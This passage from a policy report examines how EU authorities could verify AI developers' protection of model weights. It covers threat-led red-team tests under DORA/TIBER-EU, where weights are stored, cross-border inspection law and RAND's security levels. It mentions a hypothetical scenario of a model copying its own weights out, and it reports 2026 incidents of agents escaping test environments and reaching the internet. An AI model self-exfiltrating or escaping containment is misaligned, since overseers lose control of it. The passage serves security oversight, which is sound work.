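The attack must last at least 12 weeks and target the systems the bank uses every day. Attacking a copy would be safer but would not show how the bank's staff respond, so the bank accepts some risk of a crash or lost data. The control team can suspend the test at any time, and the testers may not destroy equipment without permission or deliberately interrupt a critical function.

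The testers may get stuck because the defences work or because the test gives them less time than a real attacker would have. The control team can then give them help, known as a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's access to the internal network. The testers record this help so that readers of the final report know which barriers the testers overcame without it.

The defenders may notice the attack and treat it as real. The control team then has to stop them from calling the police, preferably without revealing the test. If secrecy becomes impossible, the testers and defenders can continue together as a last resort, and this time counts towards the 12 weeks.

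### Disclosure, replay and repairs

After the attack, the head of the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to report which flags they reached, how, and what help they received. The defenders then write their own report, matching each step of the attack with what they detected at the time.

The testers and the defenders replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end. They also discuss what the testers could have achieved with more time, and examine weaknesses the testers had no chance to test. This may be the most valuable part for the defenders, because the testers can help them understand the security log by explaining the entries the attack caused.

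Once the authority confirms that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. The plan must give the cause of each weakness, the proposed repair, the people responsible for it and the risk of leaving it undone. The authority may ask for versions of the reports without sensitive details, so that it does not hold information an attacker could use against the bank.

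The authority then issues an attestation that the bank ran the test according to the rules. It lists the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and the documents the authority examined, but gives no grade. Its main purpose is to let authorities in other countries accept the test without repeating it. TIBER-EU does not treat the outcome as pass or fail, so a bank whose testers reached every flag can receive the same kind of attestation as one whose defences held.

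If the bank uses all the preparation time and runs the shortest permitted attack, the process takes about 15 months, plus the time the authority needs to review the reports.

### What completed tests have found

Authorities have good reason to publish little about individual tests, because an account of how testers got into a bank would help real attackers. DORA's tests are also recent. The technical standards took effect in July 2025, so a firm that was notified that month and used all the time allowed would have finished in autumn 2026 at the earliest.

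DORA builds on older voluntary programmes. In *Tales from the Trenches*, a look back at six years of the Dutch programme, Branderhorst counts more than 40 TIBER tests across several sectors and countries. According to Verbond van Verzekeraars, sixteen European central banks have teams that oversee such tests. These figures show that the method is feasible, but not how often the testers reach their flags.

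The best published evidence on what testers find comes from CBEST, a similar UK programme outside EU law. The Bank of England and two other regulators published their latest findings on 21 January 2026, according to A&amp;O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026). American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that the tests again exposed gaps in basic defences, particularly in how firms install security updates and control who can log in.

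Carl Hunt, a consultant quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, noted that many of these problems had persisted for years. He also thought many firms still could not detect and respond to attacks effectively. A fault like weak login control would disprove a claim that only twelve people can export a model's weights.

### A hypothetical test of weight custody

If the EU applied this procedure to a model provider that makes the claim about the twelve people, the first difficulty would be the definition of a critical function. DORA defines it mainly by the harm that would follow if the function stopped working, but a thief can copy the weights without stopping any function. The rules for AI providers would therefore have to name custody of the weights as a critical function.

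The scope would include the storage for released and unreleased models, the servers that run them for customers, any backups and the software that grants export rights. It would also include the twelve people, the administrators who could add others to that group, and the guards and doors at the data centres. A signatory of the AI Code of Practice could start from its registry of stored copies.

The testers should not take the real weights, because someone could then steal the copy from their equipment. The control team could instead plant a meaningless file of the same size and with the same protections, so that moving it should set off the same alarms. One flag would be to reach the file, and another would be to get it out of the company. A third might be to give a new account export rights without anyone's approval.

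The first scenario might feature a criminal group with no inside help, the second an engineer who is not among the twelve, and the third a foreign intelligence service. The company might add a fourth, in which one of its models tries to copy its own weights to an outside server. TIBER-EU allows one such forward-looking scenario. After OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026, an intelligence company might class this as a known threat instead.

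DORA's requirement that tests threaten a service's availability would matter less here, since the purpose is to protect a secret. Testing an attack on integrity could still be useful, because someone who altered the weights undetected could change how the model behaves for all its users.

### What the result would mean

Suppose the testers playing the criminals make no progress for five weeks, so the control team gives them an ordinary employee's account. They use it to reach the planted file in week nine and move it out in week ten. The defenders notice in week eleven.

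The claim about the twelve people would be false, and the company would learn that its outer defences held for five weeks but its inner ones could not stop someone who had taken over one employee's account. The AI Office could then ask the company for a plan to fix that weakness, which would be more useful than a general promise to improve security.

Late detection would be a more serious failure at an AI provider than it might be at a bank. A bank can sometimes recall a fraudulent transfer, but an AI provider cannot recall copied model weights, so detection is useful mainly if it happens before the copy leaves the provider's systems.

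If the testers never reached the file, the claim would be more credible. The evidence would be much stronger if they had spent 12 weeks inside the network than if they had run out of time before getting in. The ECB calls the tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". An AI company may change its systems often, and a new data centre or a hurried model release could create a weakness the week after the testers leave. The next compulsory test might be three years away.

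### Why a good result would not rule out theft by a state

TIBER-EU acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and need not respect the legal and ethical limits that bind the testers. The testers' contract should forbid them to bribe, threaten or blackmail employees. An intelligence service could do any of these to one of the twelve. It could also place a recruit in the company years before it needed the weights, or use software flaws it had kept secret. A team of outside testers may have as few as three people, while a state could assign far more and let them work for years.

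The control team can partly make up for this with leg-ups. It could assume that a state has already recruited an engineer, and give the testers that engineer's account. The test would then measure how far the engineer could get, but not how hard it would be to recruit one or whether the company's background checks would have caught someone planted by a state.

The hardest case to test would be a betrayal by one of the twelve people with access. Under TIBER-EU, a leg-up should not give testers direct access to a flag, but this person's account would open the planted file immediately. The testers could still try to move the file out of the company, which would show whether a second person has to approve an export or whether an alarm sounds in time. Much of the remaining protection would depend on the twelve people's loyalty, which a simulated attack cannot establish.

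A good result would therefore support a limited conclusion, for example that a competent criminal group would probably need more than three months or inside help to steal the weights. A bad result would be easier to interpret, because if three testers can take the weights in ten weeks while obeying the law, a state almost certainly could too.

### What the AI Act lacks

The AI Act does not require any provider to commission a test like this. Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the model to find dangerous behaviour, but not of the company that stores it. Signatories of the Code of Practice have promised to simulate attacks, but they choose the scope themselves, and no official checks whether the defenders knew in advance.

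The Act also does not give any authority the task of overseeing such a test. The AI Office can get access to a model under Article 92, but it would learn little from this about whether an intruder could break in. If it sent experts to attack a provider without the provider's consent, they might also break computer-crime laws. Under DORA, the firm hires the testers and consents to the attack in its contract with them.

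DORA also covers a firm's suppliers, which the AI Act does not. A financial firm's contracts for technology that supports critical functions must require the supplier to cooperate in the firm's threat-led tests, and the EU also oversees the most important suppliers directly. If an AI provider keeps its weights on rented servers, the cloud company could refuse testers access to them unless its contract with the provider allowed it.

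Without an attestation, the AI Office would also find it hard to compare providers. A company that spent a year on a demanding test and one that arranged an easy test in a fortnight could both report that specialists had attacked their defences and failed. DORA's attestation would confirm that an authority had approved the scope and that the attack had lasted 12 weeks, though it would not show which company was more secure.

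TIBER-EU is open to sectors outside finance, and the ECB gives telecommunications and utilities as examples. A model provider could volunteer for a test if an authority agreed to oversee it. This would take fewer officials than regular inspections. If 15 providers each completed a test every three years, five tests would begin each year and about six would be under way at any time. Assigning a manager and a deputy to each test would take at most 12 people, and fewer if some worked on more than one test.

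The AI Office's evaluation unit is so small that the Office would struggle to keep those people separate from enforcement. A company might be reluctant to run a demanding test if the official watching it could later help build a case against the company.

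## Where are the weights, and can EU inspectors go there?

American companies seem to train their most advanced models mainly in the United States, but copies of the models they sell run in data centres in the EU. National authorities can inspect some of those data centres under EU cybersecurity law. An inspection in the United States would need the US government's consent. Several EU laws on finance and medicines have arrangements for inspections abroad, but the AI Act has none for models.

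### Where American companies train their models

OpenAI rents much of its computing power. It uses Microsoft's data centres and, since 2025, a large campus in Abilene, Texas, which runs on Oracle's cloud. In October 2025, Amazon announced the opening of Project Rainier, a group of data centres for Anthropic whose main site is in Indiana. Google trains Gemini in its own data centres. In 2023 it disclosed that it had trained the first Gemini models across several sites, which it did not name.

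None of these companies publishes a list of where it stores weights, and such a list would help a thief. The newest weights are probably at or near the training site, because the computers save copies throughout training so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Signatories of the Code of Practice have promised to keep a registry of every location that stores unreleased weights, and the AI Office could request that registry under Article 91.

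The location of the weights could change quickly, though. If a model's weights consist of a trillion numbers (parameters) stored at two bytes each, they take up two terabytes. The developer could copy them to another continent in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. If officials need weeks to arrange a visit, the developer has plenty of time to move the files.

### Copies in European data centres

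European banks and hospitals often want their data to stay in Europe, which gives American companies a commercial reason to run models there. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock service, which customers can use from cloud regions (groups of nearby data centres) such as Frankfurt, Ireland, Paris and Stockholm. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models with the option of keeping processing in one region, such as central Sweden, or within the EU. Google also offers Gemini from European regions.

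Amazon has published the clearest evidence that weights are in Europe. According to Bedrock's data-protection documentation, Amazon keeps a separate account for each model developer in every region where the service operates, and copies the developer's software into it. Amazon's staff run these accounts, and the developers cannot access them.

Microsoft's and Google's promises concern the location of customers' data, but they support a strong inference about the location of the weights, because the machines running a model must have its weights in memory. If Microsoft processes a request in Sweden, a copy of the weights must be there, at least while the model is running.

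The inference does not hold for every European customer, because cloud companies also sell "global" access, under which they may send a request from Lyon to whichever data centre has spare capacity, including one in Ohio. A promise to store data in Europe is even weaker evidence that the weights are there. OpenAI began offering European data storage to business customers in February 2025, but a company can store a conversation in Europe and still generate the replies in America.

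A few copies of the weights may be in customers' own buildings. Google sells machines that run Gemini on the premises of a company or ministry, even without an internet connection.

The weights of released models are therefore not all in the United States, contrary to a common assumption. The assumption is probably more accurate for unreleased models, which have no European customers yet, but the companies have not confirmed this.

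A thief would gain as much from stealing a released model's weights in Frankfurt as in Indiana. Inspectors in Frankfurt could find out how Amazon guards its copy, but they would learn little about who at Anthropic can export the original. A developer could also truthfully report that only twelve of its employees can export the weights, even though a cloud company's administrators might be able to reach a European copy that those twelve do not control.

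### National inspections under NIS2

Cloud companies own some of their European data centres and rent space in others from specialist operators such as Equinix. Both kinds of company must protect their systems under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law for important sectors. Their duties include controlling access, managing staff security and using encryption where appropriate.

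Article 32 of the directive lets national authorities make on-site inspections of "essential entities", which include large cloud and data-centre companies. The authorities can also carry out random checks, commission security audits, scan systems for weaknesses and demand evidence that a company applies its own policies. They do not have to suspect a breach first. These powers would let an official enter a building in Frankfurt where Amazon stores Claude's weights.

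The official might not be German, however. Under Article 26, a cloud company answers to the country where it has its main EU establishment, which is normally where it takes most of its cybersecurity decisions. If it takes them outside the EU, its main establishment is where it carries out its security operations or, failing that, where it has the most employees. Amazon's European cloud business is based in Luxembourg, and Microsoft's and Google's are in Ireland. If Luxembourg is responsible for Amazon, its authority can ask Germany's to inspect the Frankfurt site.

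Member states had to turn NIS2 into national law by October 2024. In May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of them for missing the deadline, including Ireland and Luxembourg, the two countries most likely to supervise the big American cloud providers.

A NIS2 inspection would also concern the cloud company's duties rather than the model developer's. An inspector could ask whether Amazon encrypts its disks and who can enter the server room, but would have no obvious reason under the directive to ask how Anthropic, in San Francisco, chooses who may export weights. The AI Office cannot order a NIS2 inspection.

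A developer might itself fall under NIS2 if selling access to its model counts as a cloud service. The directive defines a cloud service as on-demand access to a "scalable and elastic pool" of shared computing resources, which describes a model's API fairly well. But the developer could reply that it sells answers rather than computing resources. It could run its own data centre without becoming a "data centre service" provider, because the directive's preamble excludes centres that a company operates for its own purposes.

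### The rule against enforcing the law abroad

International lawyers distinguish between a state's power to make rules and its power to enforce them. A state may regulate conduct abroad that affects its own market, but it may not send officials into another country to enforce those rules without that country's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this limit on enforcement in 1927 in the *Lotus* case, a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea.

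The EU courts take a broad view of the EU's power to make rules for conduct abroad. In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the president of the General Court summarised the case law, under which EU law may apply to a company's conduct anywhere if it is implemented in the EU or has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects there. A developer that sells its model to Europeans easily meets this condition, so the EU can require it to secure a data centre in Texas.

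The EU can also ask the developer by letter how it does so. The president reasoned that the Commission could not effectively investigate companies outside the Union without the power to request information from them, but a written request does not get EU officials into a site in the United States.

The developer's permission may not be enough for a visit, because the state has authority over the territory. Countries differ in how strictly they apply this principle. Switzerland, where several American AI companies have research offices, makes it a crime to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. If a developer in California invited Commission officials to visit, the US government might not object, but the Commission would be unwise to assume that.

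EU laws deal with the problem in several ways:

| EU rules | Who must agree to a visit outside the EU | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Subsidies Regulation | The foreign government must not object | The Commission decides on the facts it has |
| DORA, for critical technology suppliers | The supplier must consent, and the foreign authority must not object | Overseers rely on documents and take the missing inspection into account |
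| EMIR, for clearing houses | The clearing house consents in advance, and the foreign authority must not object | The clearing house can lose its EU recognition |
| ECB banking supervision | The local authorities must consent | The ECB puts pressure on the parent bank in the EU |
| Medicines agreement with the United States | Each side normally accepts the other's inspections | A factory that refuses inspection can lose access to the market |
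| AI Act, for model providers | No procedure for a visit | No specific consequence |

### Foreign subsidies and the Nuctech case

The Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since July 2023, allows the Commission to investigate companies that may have an unfair advantage in the EU because a foreign government supports them. Article 14 covers inspections inside the Union. Article 15 covers inspections outside it, for which the Commission must officially notify the government of the country where it wants to inspect and may also ask for the company's consent.

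If a company refuses an inspection or withholds information, Article 16 lets the Commission decide on the "facts available", and the result may be worse for the company than if it had cooperated. The EU's older anti-subsidy rules allow the same thing. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026), a newsletter article, describes a case from around 2010 in which Chinese banks would not disclose details of loans they had made to paper manufacturers. The Commission instead used the higher interest rates of lower-rated Taiwanese companies and concluded that the Chinese loans were subsidies.

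Such a rule would shift some of the risk of a refusal to the AI developer. If a developer kept inspectors out of a data centre, the Commission could assume that the developer had no record of who entered. The AI Act has no such rule for model providers, so the Commission would have to prove that security was inadequate without having seen the site.

In the Nuctech case, the Commission sought evidence abroad less directly, through subsidiaries in the EU. Its officials inspected the Polish and Dutch subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, between 23 and 26 April 2024 and asked for several employees' mailboxes. The subsidiaries replied that the mailboxes belonged to Chinese citizens and were on the parent company's servers in China. The Commission told them to preserve the emails and produce them anyway.

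The subsidiaries went to court, arguing that the Commission was extending its powers into China and that obeying it could break Chinese criminal law. On 12 August 2024, the General Court's president refused to suspend the inspection. The subsidiaries had not shown that they were unable to open the mailboxes, for example from laptops connected to the Chinese servers, or that they had asked the Chinese authorities for permission to transfer the emails. The president added that EU law, not Chinese law, determines whether the Commission's decision is valid. If companies could avoid investigation by storing data abroad, they would have a reason to do so.

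The vice-president of the Court of Justice also refused interim relief on 21 March 2025, as Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) recounts. The vice-president treated possible Chinese fines as financial harm, which a company can usually recover from, and found the risk of criminal penalties too uncertain. This is the latest known ruling. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation in December 2025.

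Neither ruling settles the law, because a judge considering interim relief asks only whether the company has an arguable case and urgently needs protection. The General Court heard the main action on 14 April 2026 and had not ruled when Simmons & Simmons reviewed the case in June. Nuctech told the judges that it had handed over data "under duress" (Crofts, 2026, *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid*). It also argued that the Commission was interfering with a company's freedom to design its own computer systems (Crofts, 2026, *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands*). The judges asked whether that freedom could undermine the EU's enforcement powers.

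On 15 May 2026, China's justice ministry declared the Commission's cross-border measures improper and forbade any organisation or individual to help carry them out. The ministry accused the EU of "arbitrarily demanding broad and unnecessary information", in Geopolitechs' translation. Nuctech, which previously had to convince European judges that Chinese law might prevent it from complying, can now point to a government order.

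The interim rulings would strengthen the AI Office's case for using an Article 75a inspection in Dublin to read files stored in the United States. A provider could reply that the Foreign Subsidies Regulation expressly covers information accessible to the inspected company, while Article 75a does not. In *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024), Skadden expects the reasoning to affect inspections under competition law, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Simmons & Simmons thinks it could extend to AI law.

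A developer might respond by cutting off its European offices' access to files such as security logs. Officials in Dublin could not then ask an employee there to display them. Limiting access is also good security practice, so it would be hard to prove that the company had done it to avoid inspection. Even a complete victory for the Commission in Nuctech would only give officials in Dublin access to files, not physical access to a server room in Oregon.

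### DORA and the suppliers of cloud services

DORA gives EU authorities direct oversight of technology suppliers on which the financial sector depends. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate these suppliers as critical, and one of the three becomes each supplier's lead overseer. Banks may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation.

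In their July 2025 oversight guide, the European Supervisory Authorities (2025) expect the subsidiary to have the authority and technical capacity to retrieve the information that overseers need. They also expect its managers to be senior enough to make commitments on the supplier's behalf, and its offices to have enough space for an on-site inspection.

Inside the Union, overseers can enter a supplier's premises, examine its systems and seal rooms or records. They normally give reasonable notice, but not in an emergency or if it would make the inspection less effective. If a supplier resists, national authorities may eventually require banks to end their contracts with it. Overseers can also impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a supplier with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €550,000 a day, or roughly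 €100 million in total.

The overseers may visit sites outside the EU only if dealing with the subsidiary and visiting premises in the EU are not enough. The visit must be necessary for their work and directly related to services for EU financial firms. They also have fewer powers abroad. For example, Article 36 lets them enter a foreign site and copy records, but not seal the building.

If the supplier or its government refuses an inspection, the overseers must work from the available facts and documents. They must explain the consequences of not being able to inspect and take them into account in their recommendations to the supplier. A supplier that rejects a recommendation without a good explanation can expect the overseers to name it publicly. The AI Office has no similar procedure for recording what it could not check.

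The authorities published their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The 19 names include the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and the data-centre operators Equinix and InterXion, according to PwC Legal. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* also lists Oracle's Dutch company. The list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

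In their 2026 work programme, the European Supervisory Authorities (2025) planned to complete their first full cycle of oversight that year. There appears to be no public record of them inspecting a critical supplier, although they could have done so without announcing it.

Several companies on the list also run AI models for customers in Europe. DORA's inspection power covers systems that help provide technology services to financial firms. If a bank in Frankfurt uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, financial overseers might therefore be able to examine the servers that run Claude and hold a copy of its weights. They would be looking for risks to the bank, though, and DORA does not authorise them to inspect on the AI Office's behalf.

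### Clearing houses that consent in advance

A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a financial contract and pays if one of them cannot. EU banks use some clearing houses outside the EU, and the failure of a large one could spread losses to them. Under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), ESMA, the EU's securities authority, directly supervises foreign clearing houses that are systemically important to the EU. The two it has classified this way, LCH Ltd and ICE Clear Europe, are both in London.

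To gain EU recognition, a clearing house of this kind must sign a statement unconditionally agreeing to hand over any document within three working days of a request and to let ESMA into its premises. It must also provide an independent lawyer's opinion that this consent is valid and enforceable under local law, so that it cannot later argue that local law forbids an inspection. ESMA must notify the foreign authority before it inspects.

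A clearing house that breaks its promise can lose its recognition and, as a result, much of its business with EU banks. The EU might hesitate to use such a powerful sanction. After Brexit, the Commission repeatedly extended the temporary decision that lets EU banks keep using London's clearing houses, most recently until June 2028, because ending access suddenly would have been risky for the banks themselves.

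A version for AI would require a developer to consent to inspections before selling a systemic-risk model in the EU. The US government could still object to a visit, but the company would already have agreed to it. The EU's leverage would depend on how easily European companies could do without the model. If thousands of them had built products on it, a threat to remove it from the market might not be credible.

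### Banks and medicines

The ECB can make cooperation agreements with bank supervisors outside the EU. These typically cover information-sharing and help with visits, but they depend on goodwill because they create no legal obligations for the Union or its member states. In August 2021, for example, the ECB signed one with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which wanted to oversee European banks that trade certain derivatives under American rules. Each side benefits from access to the other's territory and has reason to fear losing it.

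If a foreign supervisor refuses to let ECB inspectors into a subsidiary, the ECB still supervises the parent bank in the EU. It can demand the subsidiary's records from the parent and, if it cannot judge the risk, require the parent to hold more capital. The AI Office usually cannot act through an EU parent in this way when it deals with an American developer, because the developer's parent company is in the United States.

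Medicines regulators have gone further and made many visits unnecessary. Since November 2017, the EU and the United States have relied on each other's inspections of many medicine factories under a mutual recognition agreement. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has inspected a factory in New Jersey, European regulators can normally use its findings instead of sending their own team. The two sides first spent years comparing their laws and inspection methods. The FDA recognised the EU's national authorities in stages, finishing in July 2019.

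Both sides kept the right to inspect factories in the other's territory when they consider it necessary. A medicine factory has strong reasons to admit foreign inspectors even if the inspectors cannot force entry. Under US law, a drug from a factory that refuses an FDA inspection counts as adulterated, and the United States can block it at the border.

The main obstacle to mutual recognition for model weights is that no US agency appears to have the task of regularly inspecting how AI developers protect them, so the EU has no American inspections to recognise. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as adequate security before either could rely on the other's conclusions.

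### A representative instead of a subsidiary

Article 54 of the AI Act requires a model provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places a model on the market. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met any extra duties for models with systemic risk. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, give the AI Office information on request and cooperate with the Office. A representative that believes the provider is breaking the Act must end the arrangement and inform the Office.

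This can give the Office an early warning, but it gives officials very little to inspect. The representative may be a small company whose business is to represent foreign firms, with a few employees and some documents. It does not need engineers, access to the provider's computers or space for inspectors. Under DORA, by contrast, a critical supplier's subsidiary needs the technical means to retrieve information from the rest of the group.

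If the AI Office wanted to check the claim about the twelve people, a DORA-style subsidiary should be able to open the list of accounts on a screen in Dublin, while a representative under Article 54 could forward the question to California and pass on the reply.

Several large developers have proper European offices, which may be able to do more than the Act requires. But a company could reduce those offices' access and still comply with Article 54.

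### The position of the US government

The US government opposes much of the EU's digital enforcement against American companies. In February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative's office named European companies that could face restrictions in retaliation for EU digital rules, including the French model developer Mistral AI.

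The dispute intensified in July 2026. On 21 July, US lawmakers were urging President Donald Trump to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Section 301 allows the US government to impose tariffs on countries whose policies it considers unfair to American business.

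Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act. Trump announced a Section 301 investigation on 24 July and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). He also threatened the EU with high tariffs, according to 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是"301调查"？*, published by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. The same article reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained that the EU's fines on Google alone had exceeded 2% of the EU's budget.

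These statements concern fines and platform rules, not the security of model weights. But the US government would receive a request to visit a data centre in Texas during a trade dispute, and might well see it as another attempt to control American companies. It could also object on security grounds, because foreign officials would learn how the country's most valuable models are protected.

On the other side of the argument, the United States demands similar access abroad. Besides the FDA's visits to foreign factories, American officials inspect the foreign auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges. For years China refused to let them inspect auditors there. In 2020, Congress passed a law under which these auditors' clients could be removed from American exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in.

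The United States also has an interest in preventing China or anyone else from stealing weights, so it might accept a visit that its own officials led and the Commission joined, especially if the developer asked for it. It could instead copy China's order in the Nuctech case and forbid American companies to cooperate. A developer's office in Dublin would then have to choose between paying an EU fine and breaking US law, even if the Commission had asked only for files.

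## What can be verified only by being there?

Officials in Brussels can check who may export a model's weights if the provider gives them access to its live permission system, but they have to be on site to inspect discarded hard drives. How much a visit adds therefore depends on what the provider claims. A provider might make claims about six things: its doors, its network, how fast data can leave, how many people have access, its discarded hardware and the habits of its staff.

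### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, describes specific measures behind most of these claims. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and defined five security levels. In its summary of the same title, Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights.

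Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The first two consist mostly of good general practice, such as encrypting the weights. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading intelligence services. A company at level 5 could plausibly claim to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion.

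RAND meant the levels as a rough guide to what each set of measures can achieve, not as a standard. Its experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Officials could use the levels to decide what to look for, but the AI Act doesn't mention them. A company that lacks a particular measure may also still be secure.

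### Doors and guards

At level 3, every route from a public space to the servers has at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards look for intruders about once an hour, and somebody searches carefully for unauthorised devices about once a month.

A floor plan shows where the doors should be, and badge records show who badged through them. Neither reveals that smokers prop open a fire door, because nobody swipes a badge there. An official with live access to the cameras could watch people arrive for work, but only where the company has installed a camera.

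Officials on site can walk every route and try the doors. They are less likely to learn how the guards treat a stranger, because the guards know who the officials are. Testers posing as air-conditioning engineers would learn this, and RAND recommends physical security tests from level 3 upwards.

### A separate network

At level 4, a company keeps its weights on physically separate equipment with only a few defined connections. At level 5, it keeps all copies except those in production use on a network with no outside connection. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each copy to an enclave within a single building.

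A network diagram shows only the intended design, and remote access can't confirm that the network is isolated. If an official can log in from Brussels, it isn't. A failed login shows only that one route is closed, and the official still can't see what is inside.

Inspectors can follow the cables and may notice a modem that isn't on the diagram, but they won't see a wrong setting inside a switch. RAND suggests a more direct test at security level 4. The company would place software beside the weights, and the software would constantly try to copy itself and contact an internet address.

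Such a separation failed in Anthropic's incidents in the summer of 2026, when a misunderstanding with a testing partner left test machines online. The Record identifies the partner as Irregular, which also helped write the RAND report, and adds that the organisations the models broke into had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records. By September it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four tests in which models reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

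An official standing next to those machines would probably have seen nothing wrong. The records revealed the problem, but only after the models had got out.

### How fast data can leave

A limit on outgoing data can protect the weights even if nobody notices a theft in progress, because the files are so large. For level 4, RAND suggests limiting the total data that leaves the protected equipment in a year to about 5% of the size of the weights. The company would enforce this limit with hardware, such as low-capacity cables.

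For a two-terabyte model, 5% is 100 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to copy the whole model, compared with less than half an hour over a fast connection. But RAND warns that a thief may not need the whole model. A version compressed to four bits per parameter could still work well. For a model with a trillion parameters, that version would take up half a terabyte, which the thief could copy in five years. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, which would cut the time to two years.

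The experts also disagreed about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought it would obstruct legitimate work without stopping thieves.

An official can measure the speed of a connection remotely. A constant limit of 100 gigabytes a year is about three kilobytes per second, so a one-megabyte test file should take roughly five minutes to arrive. If it arrives in a second, the limit isn't working as described. But this tests only the connection the company has provided. On site, officials could count the cables leaving the room and ask about any that are missing from the company's list. Testers would look for other ways around the limit, such as carrying a drive out of the building.

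### How many people have access

At level 3, RAND would set a different limit for each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights if a limit on output prevents them from copying much, up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. A provider with twelve people who can export the weights would meet the limit on copying, but it might have hundreds who can use the weights in other ways. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a total in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

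Remote access works well for checking who holds permissions, because a search of the live permission system gives the same list in Brussels as in the server room. A visit also identifies people who have no account but can touch the machines, such as a technician who replaces faulty drives. A simulated attack shows whether someone outside the authorised group can gain the same rights.

### Discarded drives

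Data centres regularly replace failed hard drives, and a company may claim that it destroys every drive that has held model weights. It can support this claim with a certificate for each serial number. An official working remotely could also see when a drive stopped responding, but not what happened to it afterwards.

In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley $35 million over old equipment that held customers' data. The bank had hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data, and some of the drives ended up for sale on an internet auction site.

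At a data centre, officials could take ten drives from the bin awaiting destruction, compare their serial numbers with the inventory and connect one to a reader. If the company has encrypted the weights and stored the key elsewhere, the drive should contain nothing usable. Officials could also check whether any drives listed in the inventory as awaiting destruction are missing. Testers might also try to collect a drive by posing as the recycling firm.

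### Written procedures and actual habits

From level 3 up, two people must approve any change to sensitive code. At level 4, at least 24 hours must pass between the proposal and the approval, so that an intruder who controls two employees' computers can't get a change approved overnight.

Officials can learn a lot about a rule that a second person must approve changes from the approval records, which they can read anywhere. If the second person approves every change within ten seconds, that person probably isn't reading the changes. But the records won't show that one engineer leaves a security key plugged in so that a colleague can approve changes for both of them.

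ECB inspectors use walk-throughs to look for gaps like this. But people tend to follow the rules when watched, so a visitor may see unusually good behaviour. Testers could submit a suspicious change and see whether the second person stops it.

### The six claims compared

| Claim | Documents show | Remote access shows | A visit shows | A simulated attack shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only authorised people can reach the servers | Planned doors and recorded entries | What the company's cameras and badge readers capture | Every route in the building, including unrecorded ones | Whether guards and locks stop an intruder |
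| The network holding the weights is separate | The intended design | Whether one particular outside route is open | Unlisted cables and devices, but not hidden settings | Whether testers can find a way in or out |
| Data can leave only slowly | The stated limit | The actual speed of the connection provided | Connections missing from the company's list | Whether testers can get around the limit |
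| Twelve people can export the weights | Authorised accounts | Current permissions | People without an account who can touch the machines | Whether anyone else can obtain the rights |
| The company destroys old drives | Certificates and serial numbers | When a drive went offline | Whether drives are missing, intact or readable | Whether an outsider can get hold of one |
| Staff follow the procedure | The procedure and past approvals | The timing and pattern of approvals | How staff explain and perform the task when watched | What staff do when they don't know it is a test |

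A visit is clearly better than remote access for checking doors and old drives. For permissions and approval records, remote access is about as good and much cheaper. Simulated attacks give the most direct evidence on most of the claims, but a failed attack proves little about the routes the testers didn't try.

### What a provider can keep out of view

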